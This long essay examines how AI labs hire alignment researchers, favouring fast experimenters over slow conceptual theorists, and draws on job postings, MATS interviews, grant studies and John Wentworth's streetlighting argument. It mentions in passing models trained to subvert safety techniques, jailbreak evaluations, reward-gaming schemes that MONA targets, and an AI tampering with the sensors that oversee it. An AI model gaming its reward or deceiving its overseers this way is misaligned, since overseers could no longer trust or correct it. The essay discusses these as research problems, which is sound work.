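# Hiring for speed in AI safety research and the case for slow conceptual work

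## What the job postings ask for

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to keep AI from doing serious harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable AI models, each have teams working on alignment. Those teams advertise mainly for people who can run experiments, and often ask for speed. Some alignment researchers object that this hiring excludes people who would spend years on concepts and theory, and that nobody will solve alignment without them. Others answer that frequent experiments keep the research grounded in evidence.

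In empirical alignment research, people train, test or inspect existing AI models and learn from the results. Anthropic gives an example from its Fellows Program, a research placement it funds. Fellows took a "teacher" model that liked owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too, but only if both models shared the same base model. Work like this has a short feedback loop, meaning researchers can try something, see the result and correct course quickly. For example, they can swap the base model, train again and check whether the student still prefers owls.

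Conceptual alignment research is work on definitions, arguments and theory that neither an experiment nor a formal proof can settle directly. For example, in an older hiring post, DeepMind described a failure of alignment as a case where an AI system "knowingly acts against the wishes of its designers". A team can hardly test for such failures without some account of what it means for a neural network to do something knowingly. Measurement can't provide that account, because choosing what to measure already assumes one.

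Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what goals, beliefs and agency are, and its researchers want results that apply to any future AI. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it is about to build a successor that follows the same rule. One way to approve the successor would be to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, makes this difficult because it implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. A typical question in agent foundations is how such an AI could still trust its successor, and experiments on today's language models will not answer it.

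### Anthropic's alignment team

Anthropic's posting for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, online in January 2026, has the clearest preference for speed. It lists preferring "fast-moving collaborative projects to extensive solo efforts" as a sign of a good fit. Anthropic also wants significant engineering experience and some experience of "empirical AI research projects", and it conducts all interviews for the role in Python. The sample projects, none of which is theoretical, include training language models to subvert the company's own safety techniques and building tools to evaluate jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

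These demands probably don't carry equal weight. The line about fast-moving projects appears under "You may be a good fit if you", and Anthropic adds that candidates need not have every skill the job requires. The Python interview is harder to avoid. A good programmer who would rather spend two years on an experiment may well pass it, but a philosopher who cannot program will fail, however quickly they work.

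The team's research topics are broader than its hiring criteria. One of the seven listed topics is model welfare, which includes the highly conceptual question of whether AI models have moral status. Anthropic recruits for this work with the same list of engineering skills.

Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, online in April 2024, already had the lines about fast-moving projects and empirical experience. A job-board copy of a later version, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), is dated June 30. By then Anthropic had dropped "Science" from the title and set the salary at $350,000 to $500,000, up from $315,000 to $340,000 in January. It had kept the preference for fast-moving projects, the request for empirical experience, the Python interviews and the description of AI research as "an empirical science". The preference for speed, whatever explains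 it, therefore predates the rush of late 2026 by more than two years.

Anthropic puts the "empirical science" line in the standard text at the foot of its research postings, including those for jobs unrelated to alignment. In the same paragraph, the company says that the highest-impact AI research will be "big science", that it works as one team on a few large efforts, and that AI research has as much in common with physics and biology as with traditional computer science. Physics employs many theorists, so the comparison alone doesn't exclude theory. Anthropic also describes impact as progress on "long-term goals of steerable, trustworthy AI", rather than on smaller and more specific puzzles. A slow project could have impact in that sense.

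### Elsewhere in the company

Some other Anthropic postings are more businesslike. In *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens*, a general role in large-scale machine learning, Anthropic asks for people who are "results-oriented, with a bias towards flexibility and impact". It uses the same phrase in *Research Engineer, Reward Models Platform*, where it also wants someone who can "ship quickly". The person in that job builds tools that turn days of manual experimentation into hours. Both postings were online in January 2026, and neither is for an alignment team. The phrase "speed and impact" would be a summary, since Anthropic doesn't use it in any of these postings, and the line about impact comes from different jobs than the line about fast-moving alignment projects.

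Anthropic doesn't ask for speed in every alignment role. For its Alignment Finetuning team, which trains models towards honesty and good character, the company wants people who "excel at turning research ideas into working code" and states no preference for fast projects over slow ones (Anthropic's *\[Expression of Interest\] Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning*, also online in January 2026). For interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, Anthropic wants people who enjoy "team science" and are comfortable with "messy experimental science", in a field whose first textbook "is years away". Candidates should be able to run experiments both quickly in toy settings and at scale in large models.

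Anthropic's stated values, which include "Do the simple thing that works", have the same emphasis as its job postings. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world* (as of November 2026), the company says it takes an empirical approach and cares about the size of its impact, not the sophistication of its methods. It adds that this doesn't mean haphazard work, and that staff should start with the simplest answer they can find and improve it step by step.

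That advice is sensible when someone can check whether the result works. People who favour slow conceptual work tend to think nobody can do that yet for alignment. But on the same careers page, Anthropic tells applicants to put interesting independent research or a thoughtful blog post at the top of their resume, and says about half its technical staff had no prior experience in machine learning. Solo thinking can therefore help an applicant get noticed, even if the technical interviews that follow use live coding tools.

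### The Anthropic Fellows Program

The Fellows Program is one of the main ways for people from outside the field to enter Anthropic's safety work. Fellows spend four months on an empirical research question, with a stipend, about $15,000 a month for computing, and a mentor from the company. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it. They aim to produce a public output such as a paper. The original pilot, which Anthropic announced for March 2025, was six months long and aimed for every fellow to produce a first-authored or co-first-authored paper.

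For its May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic wanted applicants with a strong technical background and fluent Python who "can implement ideas quickly and communicate clearly". They did not need a PhD, published papers or a background in machine learning. The company says physicists and mathematicians have done well in the program. However, they get in by doing experiments. Someone with a question about the nature of agency that needs two years of work cannot pursue it in a four-month empirical project that starts from a mentor's pitch.

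Anthropic has published several figures on how fellows fare, and they cover different groups:

- In an earlier text of the program's page, Anthropic reported on the first cohort alone: over 80% produced papers and over 40% later joined the company full-time.
- In the posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic gave the same percentages for "previous cohorts", and the 40% was now the share who received a full-time offer.
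- In a version from July 2026, Anthropic (2026) assigned the 80% to "one of our earlier cohorts" and put full-time offers at 25–50% across previous cohorts.
- On the page online in November 2026, Anthropic counted more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Over 65% had published work from their fellowship, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined full-time.

The last set is the best guide to the program as a whole. Anthropic planned for only 10 to 15 people in the first cohort, so the 80% may be based on about a dozen researchers. The lower figure doesn't show that later fellows did worse, since some of the 200 may still have been writing up their work. Most fellows produce something public from a few months of work, which is what Anthropic selects them to do.

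### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's alignment postings read much like Anthropic's. In *Researcher, Alignment*, online in November 2026, OpenAI wants people who enjoy "fast-paced, collaborative, and cutting-edge research environments" and can turn an ambiguous question about model behaviour into a concrete experiment. It lists the steps as formulating a hypothesis, building the evaluation or intervention, running it, analysing the result, and deciding what the evidence supports. OpenAI also describes the team as "focusing on risks that we can quantify". This restricts the team's subject matter, because nobody knows how to quantify some of the risks that worry theorists most.

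Postings from other OpenAI teams vary. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science*, online in June 2026, describes the usual fast-paced environment but also lists "mathematical rigor", in support of "measurable experiments", and the ability to work with "high independence". OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, online the same month, offers "longer-horizon research" alongside short deployment sprints, but scopes projects at three to six months, which a theorist would not consider long. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, online in September 2026, has the bluntest wording. The team works on the safety of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, and wants "strong executors" to work on "urgent, practical problems", with no earlier safety experience required.

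Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team also hires for speed. The team works on risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work. Its 2026 hiring post asks for self-starters and team players, explaining, "We need to get things done and execute fast." Researchers must also be fairly skilled engineers. But the team sees its work as driven more by conceptual arguments about future AI than the work of its counterparts at Anthropic and OpenAI. Its reason for relying on these arguments is that much research on current systems won't carry over to the systems that pose serious risks.

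One of its examples is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge assess claims too hard to check directly. Another is MONA, a training method meant to stop a model from learning multi-step schemes for gaming its reward. Both required researchers to reason about a failure that current models might not yet show, and then build something to test. The team admits that this approach probably made it late to some useful work on present-day models. It also says it usually targets AI at a roughly human level, not superintelligence. This is therefore conceptual work tied to experiments, and fairly different from agent foundations.

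Unusually, the team also lets candidates use AI coding agents in every engineering interview, and it expects most candidates who don't use them to fail. It cares mostly about how productive a person is with these tools. This might help a theorist who isn't a fluent programmer, but the team still wants engineering skill.

### Speed, teamwork and experiment

Anthropic's phrase "fast-moving collaborative projects" combines two preferences, one for fast work over slow and one for teams over individuals. A preference for experiment over theory is separate, and work can fit any one of the three without fitting the others. Finding the Higgs boson took teams of thousands of physicists decades of experimental work. A logician working alone can refute a proposed definition of agency in an afternoon with one counterexample.

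The table sorts the alignment and safety postings by what each employer asks for under each heading.

| Posting | Speed | Teamwork | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | "fast-moving" projects | collaborative over solo | empirical project experience |
| Anthropic, Alignment Finetuning | no request | works across teams | model training and experiments |
| Anthropic, interpretability | quick experiments in toy settings | "team science" | "messy experimental science" |
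| Anthropic, Fellows Program | "implement ideas quickly" | collaborative environment | empirical project |
| OpenAI, Alignment | "fast-paced" | team player | concrete experiments |
| OpenAI, Alignment Science | "fast-paced" | collaborative, but highly independent | "measurable experiments" |
| OpenAI, Agent Safety | "urgent" problems | works with other teams | trains and evaluates models |
| Google DeepMind, team's hiring post | "execute fast" | puts the team first | skilled engineers, guided by conceptual arguments |

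All the postings ask for experimental work. Many, but not all, also ask for speed, and OpenAI allows for independence in at least one role. A theorist who worked twice as fast would still not fit most of these jobs, while a patient experimenter would have a better chance. If the postings filter out conceptual researchers, they do so mostly by requiring code and experiments, and to a lesser extent by asking for speed.

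The wording of a job posting is good evidence of what an employer says it wants for one role at one time, but not of much more. Google DeepMind's formal advertisement for the same team, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), which a job board dated August 14, lists three years of software or machine-learning experience among its minimum requirements and has no line about speed. Anyone who read only that text would miss both "execute fast" and the conceptual arguments. An older DeepMind posting, *Senior Research Engineer, Alignment*, online in April 2024, advertised work on "conceptual, theoretical and empirical research projects". The wording might have changed because the work changed, or just because a different person wrote the advertisement.

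Postings also don't show who applies or who gets the job. Someone with years of experience in theory may read the list and not apply, or may apply and get an offer because someone on the team liked their blog. Interviews with hiring managers by MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, are better evidence of what employers look for when they choose. The three companies are also only part of the field, and another employer, Resolution, advertises for theorists and philosophers.

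## What hiring managers say and what studies of selection show

MATS has twice interviewed employers in AI safety about who they want to hire. In early 2024, most wanted strong experimenters. In late 2025 most still did, though by then many expected conceptual thinkers to become more valuable. The interviews record anonymous impressions, and MATS reported no data on who the interviewees later hired. MATS also has a stake in the findings, because it trains the kind of people they describe.

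### The 2024 interviews

For *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is an online name) held 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. They sorted researchers into three archetypes:

- Iterators are strong experimenters who work in short, efficient feedback loops. Ethan Perez, Neel Nanda and Chris Olah are among the examples.
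- Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory with experiment and start new research agendas. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger are examples.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research, but contribute most through management and communication that make other researchers more productive.

Most Connectors can design and run experiments, and they differ from Iterators mainly in using theory to decide which experiments are worth running. A pure theorist, such as someone who works only on agent foundations, doesn't fit any of the three archetypes. In a footnote, yams and colleagues say they believe there are few openings for theoretical work that doesn't build on current AI methods. Weak demand for Connectors therefore probably means even weaker demand for pure theorists.

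The interviewees' priorities varied with the type of employer.

| Type of employer | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with under 10 staff | Iterators | machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

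Universities rated Connectors more highly than the companies and small organisations did, but they also wanted Iterators most.

The large companies had a backlog of experiments that an experienced Iterator could start on at once. Most small organisations had formed around the vision of their founder, a Connector who needed help pursuing it and had little need for another Connector. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals in a few established directions to proposals in many speculative new ones.

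Connectors are also a risky hire. They take years to develop, produce little along the way, and learn mostly by debating with experts who have little time. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, said the ideas "would have to be really good", and that many "idea guys" didn't have them. Several others wanted managers with research vision but had noticed that people with vision tended to be worse at compromise. Most organisations would still make an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of influential ideas.

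Employers who want few Connectors may still value conceptual work, since a team might need only one Connector but depend heavily on that person. According to yams, many interviewees said things like "50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors". In the comments under the report, yams argued that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would achieve more in interpretability than 30 Iterators. Another commenter objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. This seems to me a real limit of the method, because existing organisations' hiring plans won't include researchers who might found new ones. The reply was that the team had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need.

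### How to spot a good Iterator

The tests that yams and colleagues suggest for Iterators reward speed directly. If two postdocs have spent the same time in academia, the one with substantially more papers or code contributions of equal quality is the better Iterator. If two people get the same score on CodeSignal, a commercial programming test, the one who finished sooner is stronger.

These tests make sense for a job that consists of running many experiments, but they would be a terrible way to find someone who spends three years on one definition and publishes once. Yams and colleagues don't propose them for that. Only a few interviewees thought CodeSignal scores would also predict how well people reason about AI safety. The most widely supported method for finding Connectors was extended conversation with several experts, usually over weeks.

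An employer can give hundreds of applicants a coding test but can't spend weeks talking to each of them. Fast experimenters would therefore have an advantage even at an employer that valued both kinds of researcher equally, because their strengths take less time to measure.

The interviews also led the MATS team to conclude that it should weight its intake towards Iterators, who are easier to identify, train and place. The team also wanted to avoid judging Connectors on short-term output, and to treat the program as more of a residency for them than a bootcamp. But the main research phase lasted only ten weeks at the time, which is short for a residency.

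Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, defended the emphasis on Iterators in an interview on Haimes's podcast, *Into AI Safety*. Haimes passed on a friend's complaint that the field was training paralegals when it needed lawyers. Kidd answered that Iterators do more than carry out tasks, and that good ones have strong research taste, meaning judgement about which questions are worth pursuing, and come up with new hypotheses within an existing paradigm, as he had done as a doctoral student in physics. Applicants to Nanda's MATS stream, for example, have to produce original hypotheses about interpretability in a ten-hour trial task. Kidd added that people who run labs say they already have more ideas than they can execute.

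Haimes wasn't fully persuaded, having met one or two MATS alumni with excellent technical skills who were weaker at forming a hypothesis and testing it rigorously. Kidd's account also suggests that the field doesn't act on all it knows about producing Connectors. Kidd had asked Buck Shlegeris, a prominent Connector at the safety organisation Redwood Research, how to make more people like him. Shlegeris suggested having them read game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology, but his own MATS stream doesn't work that way and typically trains Iterators.

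### The late-2025 interviews

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS's second report. Teichman calls the result a synthesis of "interview impressions, not a quantitative study". Technical employers still strongly preferred Iterators, whom Teichman now described as researchers who quickly execute experiments and implement ideas on established agendas.

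However, most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experimental work. This is a change from 2024, when interviewees' predictions about future needs showed no consistent pattern. Interviewees also expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. Teichman suggests that training people who can set agendas may have higher expected value than training more people to work on existing ones. Much of this depends on AI automating experiments before it automates conceptual research.

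A reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, and worried that the predicted jobs for Connectors and Amplifiers might never appear. Teichman replied that MATS hadn't formally checked, but that the three archetypes still seemed sound. AI companies now wanted people closer to a mix of Connector and Iterator, Teichman said, or at least Iterators with "extreme research taste". Teichman added that, if the past was any guide, the predictions were "directionally correct, but subject to change!"

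That isn't much of a track record. The two-year forecast runs to late 2027, and the 2026 postings have changed little so far. In the June version of its posting, Anthropic still asked for fast-moving projects and empirical experience. Employers may also act on the forecast by looking for better taste in the Iterators they hire, which would do little to help someone who can't run experiments.

The 2025 interviews also point to an obstacle that has little to do with speed, a shortage of senior people to supervise newcomers. Organisations therefore hired only people who needed almost no supervision. They gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to an endorsement from a colleague they trusted, than to credentials, job interviews or even publications.

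I suspect this hurts independent theorists more than any phrase in a job posting. Someone who has spent three years thinking alone may have no trusted colleague who can vouch for the work. Fellowships provide such references, but those built around experiments provide them mostly to experimenters. Some interviewees complained that three-month projects were too short to tell independent researchers from those who did well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many people but produce less research. A month is long enough to see whether someone can work in a codebase, but too short to tell whether their ideas about agency are any good.

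### Does the wording of an advertisement put people off?

Job postings may also discourage conceptual researchers from applying. The closest experiments on this question concern gender. For *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*, Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011) first counted words in about 4,100 real advertisements. Those for male-dominated fields used slightly more words linked to male stereotypes, such as "leader" and "competitive". In a sample from two Canadian job sites, such words made up 0.97% of the text for male-dominated occupations and 0.70% for female-dominated ones.

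They then wrote pairs of advertisements for the same job, one with masculine wording and one with feminine wording, and showed them to psychology students. In one experiment, 96 students rated the appeal of six jobs on a seven-point scale. Women gave the masculine versions an average of 4.16 and the feminine versions 4.50, while men slightly preferred the masculine versions. In another, 118 women each read one of two advertisements for an estate agent, and the average appeal was 3.86 for the masculine version and 4.34 for the feminine one. The masculine wording made women less likely to feel they would belong in the job, which accounted for at least part of the loss of appeal. It didn't change whether they thought they had the skills for it.

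Similarly, a theorist who reads Anthropic's line about preferring fast-moving team projects to solo work might conclude that people like them don't work there, even if they could do the job.

The size of the effect is much harder to generalize. In the experiments, masculine words made up 8.4% of the masculine advertisements, roughly eight times their share in the real ones. The students rated invented jobs for course credit, and Gaucher and colleagues didn't measure job applications. On the other hand, no student mentioned the wording as an influence, whereas Anthropic states its preference openly. Gaucher and colleagues describe experiments from 1973 with similarly open preferences, in which women were less interested in male-dominated jobs when the advertisements referred only to men.

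More basically, Gaucher and colleagues changed the wording but not the job, whereas Anthropic's line presumably describes how the team works. If it puts off someone who would hate working that way, it saves time for both the applicant and Anthropic. Rewording the posting would help only those theorists who would fit the job but wrongly think they wouldn't, and to attract the others, Anthropic would have to offer a different job.

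### Do researchers do better work with more time?

The main evidence for patience comes from biomedical funding. The working paper *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009, revised 2011) compares two ways of paying for research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appoints scientists for about five years, usually renews them at least once, is lenient at the first review and lets them change direction. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically funds a specific project for three to five years and is less forgiving of failure.

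Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes who relied mainly on NIH grants. Since HHMI doesn't choose people at random, they weighted the comparison group to resemble its appointees, then compared how each group's output changed. By their preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 97%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their own earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

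The two groups performed similarly for about three years, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four to five. This timing matters for applying the result to alignment, because an employer who judged the HHMI scientists after a four-month fellowship, or even a two-year contract, would have seen no benefit.

It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the extra time and freedom. According to the blog Nintil, the HHMI scientists already had more than twice as many top-1% papers, on average, as the comparison group before their appointment. HHMI's judges may have spotted people who were about to do great work. The blog also argues for a simpler estimate from the same paper, a 43% gain in top papers, because existing trends bias it less. Azoulay and colleagues prefer the higher figure because the weighting behind it adjusts for differences in the groups' trends before appointment.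 I find their reasoning on this point more convincing, but weighting can't correct for qualities that only the judges could see.

HHMI also gave its scientists generous budgets and detailed feedback, and they published no more papers per dollar than the NIH group. Nintil found a similar pattern in an evaluation of the NIH's Pioneer Award, a five-year grant for bold research. Its 35 winners produced more highly cited work per person than comparable scientists on ordinary grants, but fewer total citations per dollar. About 80% of the unsuccessful applicants still pursued their proposed research at least in part.

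Azoulay told MIT News that the HHMI study was "the first word on the topic, not the last", and that it didn't conclude that the NIH should turn itself into HHMI. Taken at face value, the study supports giving years of freedom to people who have already produced important work. MATS's interviewees mostly agreed, since they would make an exception for a proven Connector. The study is much weaker evidence on whether to fund an unproven one. It also measures success by citations in an established experimental science, and nobody knows whether citations would identify the right conceptual work in alignment.

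Azoulay and colleagues open with an example of the difference. In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects, and its reviewers advised him to drop the third, an attempt to target genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost everything into it. Four years later he had strong evidence that it worked, and the NIH renewed the grant. In 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the resulting techniques. The reviewers were badly wrong, but an experiment could prove it before the money ran out. A researcher with a new theory of agency might have nothing comparable to show after four years, even if the theory is correct.

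To separate the effect of time from the rest of the package, Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered 4,175 US professors a hypothetical grant of random size and length, lasting from two to ten years. Each professor picked the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five, which included working faster and pursuing riskier projects. Longer grants made professors less likely to choose speed, but made only those with tenure more likely to choose risk. A realistic change of 15–30% in a grant's design changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. About 3% of the professors they emailed completed the survey, and people may behave differently with real money.

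The finding about tenure suggests that longer projects alone wouldn't make researchers on short contracts much bolder. But *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises a 2022 study of European Research Council grants by Veugelers and colleagues, in which early-career winners were more likely than unsuccessful applicants to do risky research, while senior winners were not. That study looked at the effect of winning a grant, not of the grant's length, so both results might be right. A large grant early in a career may provide some of the security that tenure provides later.

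Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant affects who applies for it more than how the recipients work. If that holds in alignment, a five-year post for conceptual research would mainly change who applied and would do little to change how today's Iterators work.

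## The argument that slow conceptual work is filtered out

A field can lose slow researchers even if no employer turns them away, because people with no results to show tend to leave or run out of money. John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) that this kind of selection helps explain why most of the field works on easy problems. He posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field argues in public. He accuses most AI safety researchers of streetlighting, or choosing problems because they are tractable rather than because they matter most. The term comes from a joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

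### The selection model

Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each join a program such as MATS or get a short grant. Alice picks eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Bob picks debate between AI systems. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she isn't making progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he keeps working on debate and funders keep paying him.

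Nobody in this story behaves badly. Funders can't easily measure whether Bob's work makes humanity safer, but they can see that he has produced something. If Alice had stayed, she might have burned out or lost her funding for lack of output, so she would probably have stopped working on the hard problem anyway.

The effect compounds quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one. In each funding round, 5% of those still working on the hard problem and 60% of those still working on the easy one produce something visible, and only those people continue.

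| Average number remaining | Hard problem | Easy problem |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 |
| After one round | 5 | 60 |
| After two rounds | 0.25 | 36 |
| After one round of double length | 9.75 | 84 |

After two rounds, the easy problem has 144 times as many people as the hard one. That ratio doesn't depend on which problem is more valuable, so the model can explain why a field looks the way it does without showing that anything is wrong with it. Wentworth concedes it is "totally possible that the easy things are the right things to focus on". He assumes they aren't, and leaves the arguments for that to other posts.

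In the last row of the table, funders wait twice as long before they judge, and each half of the longer round offers the same independent chance of a result. People working on the hard problem then make up about 10% of those who remain, instead of 0.7%. Longer grants would weaken the filter even if funders got no better at judging ideas.

The illustration also assumes that each person's chance of producing results is independent from round to round. Suppose instead that the same five people produce results on the hard problem every round, because they are the ones making real progress. Then all five survive every round, and the filter removes only people who were making no progress. Wentworth's evidence partly fits this version. He praises the researchers at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, and says the field wasn't filtering them out, since many were making progress. The filter does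 serious harm only if some people who would eventually succeed go a long time without results.

Funders could test much of this with their own records. They could ask judges who don't know the outcomes to rate the difficulty of each applicant's first project, then check who was still working on the same problem two and four years later. Wentworth offers no such data. At least one commenter on his post describes an experience much like Alice's, with several months-long attempts on the hard version of the problem, made without funding or colleagues, that all ended in burnout.

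### What AI companies select for

Wentworth also tells a version about a company whose chief executive, Sam, wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence and needs a safety strategy. Sam consults Eliezer, who thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, and Paul, whose views might allow racing if read generously. Sam adopts Paul's view, and the version that spreads through the company is even more favorable to racing than Paul's own. The names plainly allude to OpenAI's Sam Altman, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. In this story, the company selects a convenient theory of the risk, which then determines what research looks useful. Even a reviewer who disliked most of the post agreed that AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy.

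One commenter guessed that much of the trouble starts with companies doing engineering-heavy alignment work, for which they need very good engineers. In the commenter's view, these companies end up hiring people who can make immediate progress on ready-made problems without needing to spend much time thinking about which directions matter or whether an interesting problem has any bearing on superintelligent AI.

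This fits the job postings fairly well. Anthropic's fellows, for example, choose from projects that mentors pitch. But selecting for engineering doesn't necessarily select against judgement. If the two abilities are unrelated, a company that hires on coding alone will get people with average judgement. MATS's interviewees also said they wanted Iterators with research taste. A company could find out whether its coding test rejects people with good judgement by giving everyone who takes it a second exercise, in which they choose between research problems and defend the choice to outside judges. If the people who pass the coding test choose no better than those who fail, the company is probably rejecting some of the applicants who are best at choosing problems.

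### Streetlighting or sensible priorities?

About a year after the post appeared, LessWrong's users reassessed it in the forum's annual review. The organisers had asked for in-depth reviews, "especially critical ones", of the posts likely to rank highest (*Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review*), so the reviews are better evidence of the objections than of general opinion. The most negative review of Wentworth's post argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is rightly prioritising tractable problems.

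In the illustration, a person on the easy problem is 12 times as likely to produce a result in any round, so the hard problem is the better choice only if a result there is worth more than 12 times as much. Wentworth would say it clearly is, because he thinks Bob has made no progress on any probable bottleneck, which would make Bob's results worth nothing, however easy they are to get.

One commenter disputed that valuation and called Wentworth's treatment of debate and eliciting latent knowledge massively overconfident, arguing that no theorem rules out either approach and that researchers may have stopped at the first apparent hurdle. If the commenter is right, Bob's toy results may be worth something and Alice may have left too early.

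Researchers also have trouble knowing which problems are the hard ones. Another commenter pointed out that theorists' lists of the core problems differ, and that Christiano once wrote a 27-point list of disagreements with Yudkowsky. Most theorists must therefore be wrong about something important, and a patient researcher who picks the wrong problem can spend years on it. The commenter guessed that such stubbornness had harmed alignment research about as much as streetlighting had, but didn't count cases of either.

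Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, objected that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably so, and that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth accepted that 90% of anything is bad, but complained that in alignment the bad work also attracts the most attention and imitators.

Gao answered with examples from the history of AI. For years, researchers in language and vision wrongly insisted that neural networks learned only the surface of language and that making them bigger was not progress towards intelligence. The papers that later proved most important weren't popular at first. By Gao's account, many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and almost nobody noticed the paper on scaling laws, which showed how performance improves with size.

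This is a good reason to distrust anyone who, like Wentworth, dismisses a whole research programme from the outside. But it also supports his argument in one respect, because most of the field ignored the work that mattered. A field can recover from that if the neglected researchers keep their jobs long enough to be proved right, but under the selection model they may not.

Wentworth's test for useful work is whether it will still be relevant once other researchers have solved the rest of the problem by methods nobody can yet predict. Gao thought interpretability might pass. Wentworth largely agreed, adding that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have. Researchers can already apply part of the test by checking whether a method developed on one generation of models works on the next, though they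 can't yet check whether it works on a superintelligent model.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a theorist who has worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation that pioneered agent foundations, conceded even more. He expects that the field as it stood in 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by streetlighting, but that it would take a very long time. Both men therefore think the experimenters, who publish every few months, are solving the real problems slowly. Their case for conceptual work depends heavily on how much time is left and on whether theory would solve those problems sooner, and neither gives much evidence that it would.

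A more modest argument for hiring theorists came up in a discussion started by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD. He considers mathematical theory neglected and possibly crucial, but found Wentworth's blanket dismissals silly, and thinks theory may well arrive too late or fail while mainstream methods succeed. Someone replied that experimental alignment work is valuable but has far more people, so one more researcher would do more good working on theory. That argument doesn't assume Bob's work is worthless, and an employer could accept it without changing its mind about anything it already does.

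### Flinching away

Newcomers drift towards easy problems even before any funder has judged them, which selection doesn't explain. Wentworth has a second model for this, in which a researcher called Carol is also working on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody could detect the problem, so nobody could correct it by trial and error. Carol briefly wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensors, sees nowhere to start, and turns back to something easier.

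The justification comes afterwards. Carol may add a simplifying assumption and declare the problem impossible without it, say that partial progress is still useful, or hope that near-term AIs will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider the question, because her friends treat her work as useful.

His evidence is thin. He mentions a workshop in which people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. The exercise apparently very reliably reproduced the habit of adding a false assumption. But a commenter who teaches people to think through hard problems, and sometimes deliberately tries to bring on the blank moment, reported that students go quiet and that this seems to be when the real mental work happens.

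Another commenter doubted that researchers flinch at all, since the field rewards people socially for pointing out new difficulties. They thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good in terms of the big problem, and asked why Wentworth couldn't convince those researchers otherwise. Wentworth's post argues that anyone talked out of one rationalisation will find another. That makes the theory very hard to refute, because it treats a good reason for choosing an easier problem as further evidence of flinching. To test it fairly, Wentworth would have to say in advance which reasons he would accept, then record people thinking aloud about problems with known solutions.

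One reviewer called the whole approach "armchair psychologizing". Another, more favourable reviewer found the flinching model insightful but questioned the remedy, arguing that people with well-developed curiosity and research taste can do great alignment work without trying to solve the central problem directly. On this view, researchers should aim for a deep scientific understanding of AI. An employer who agreed would give researchers more freedom without asking them to prove that each project addresses a bottleneck.

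### Recruiting at the level of a physics postdoc

Wentworth blames recruiting for both problems. He says that the main source of new alignment researchers has been university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can. The clubs attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who in his view lack the skill to see any way to start on the core problems. He would recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He doesn't care about the credential itself, and has only an undergraduate degree.

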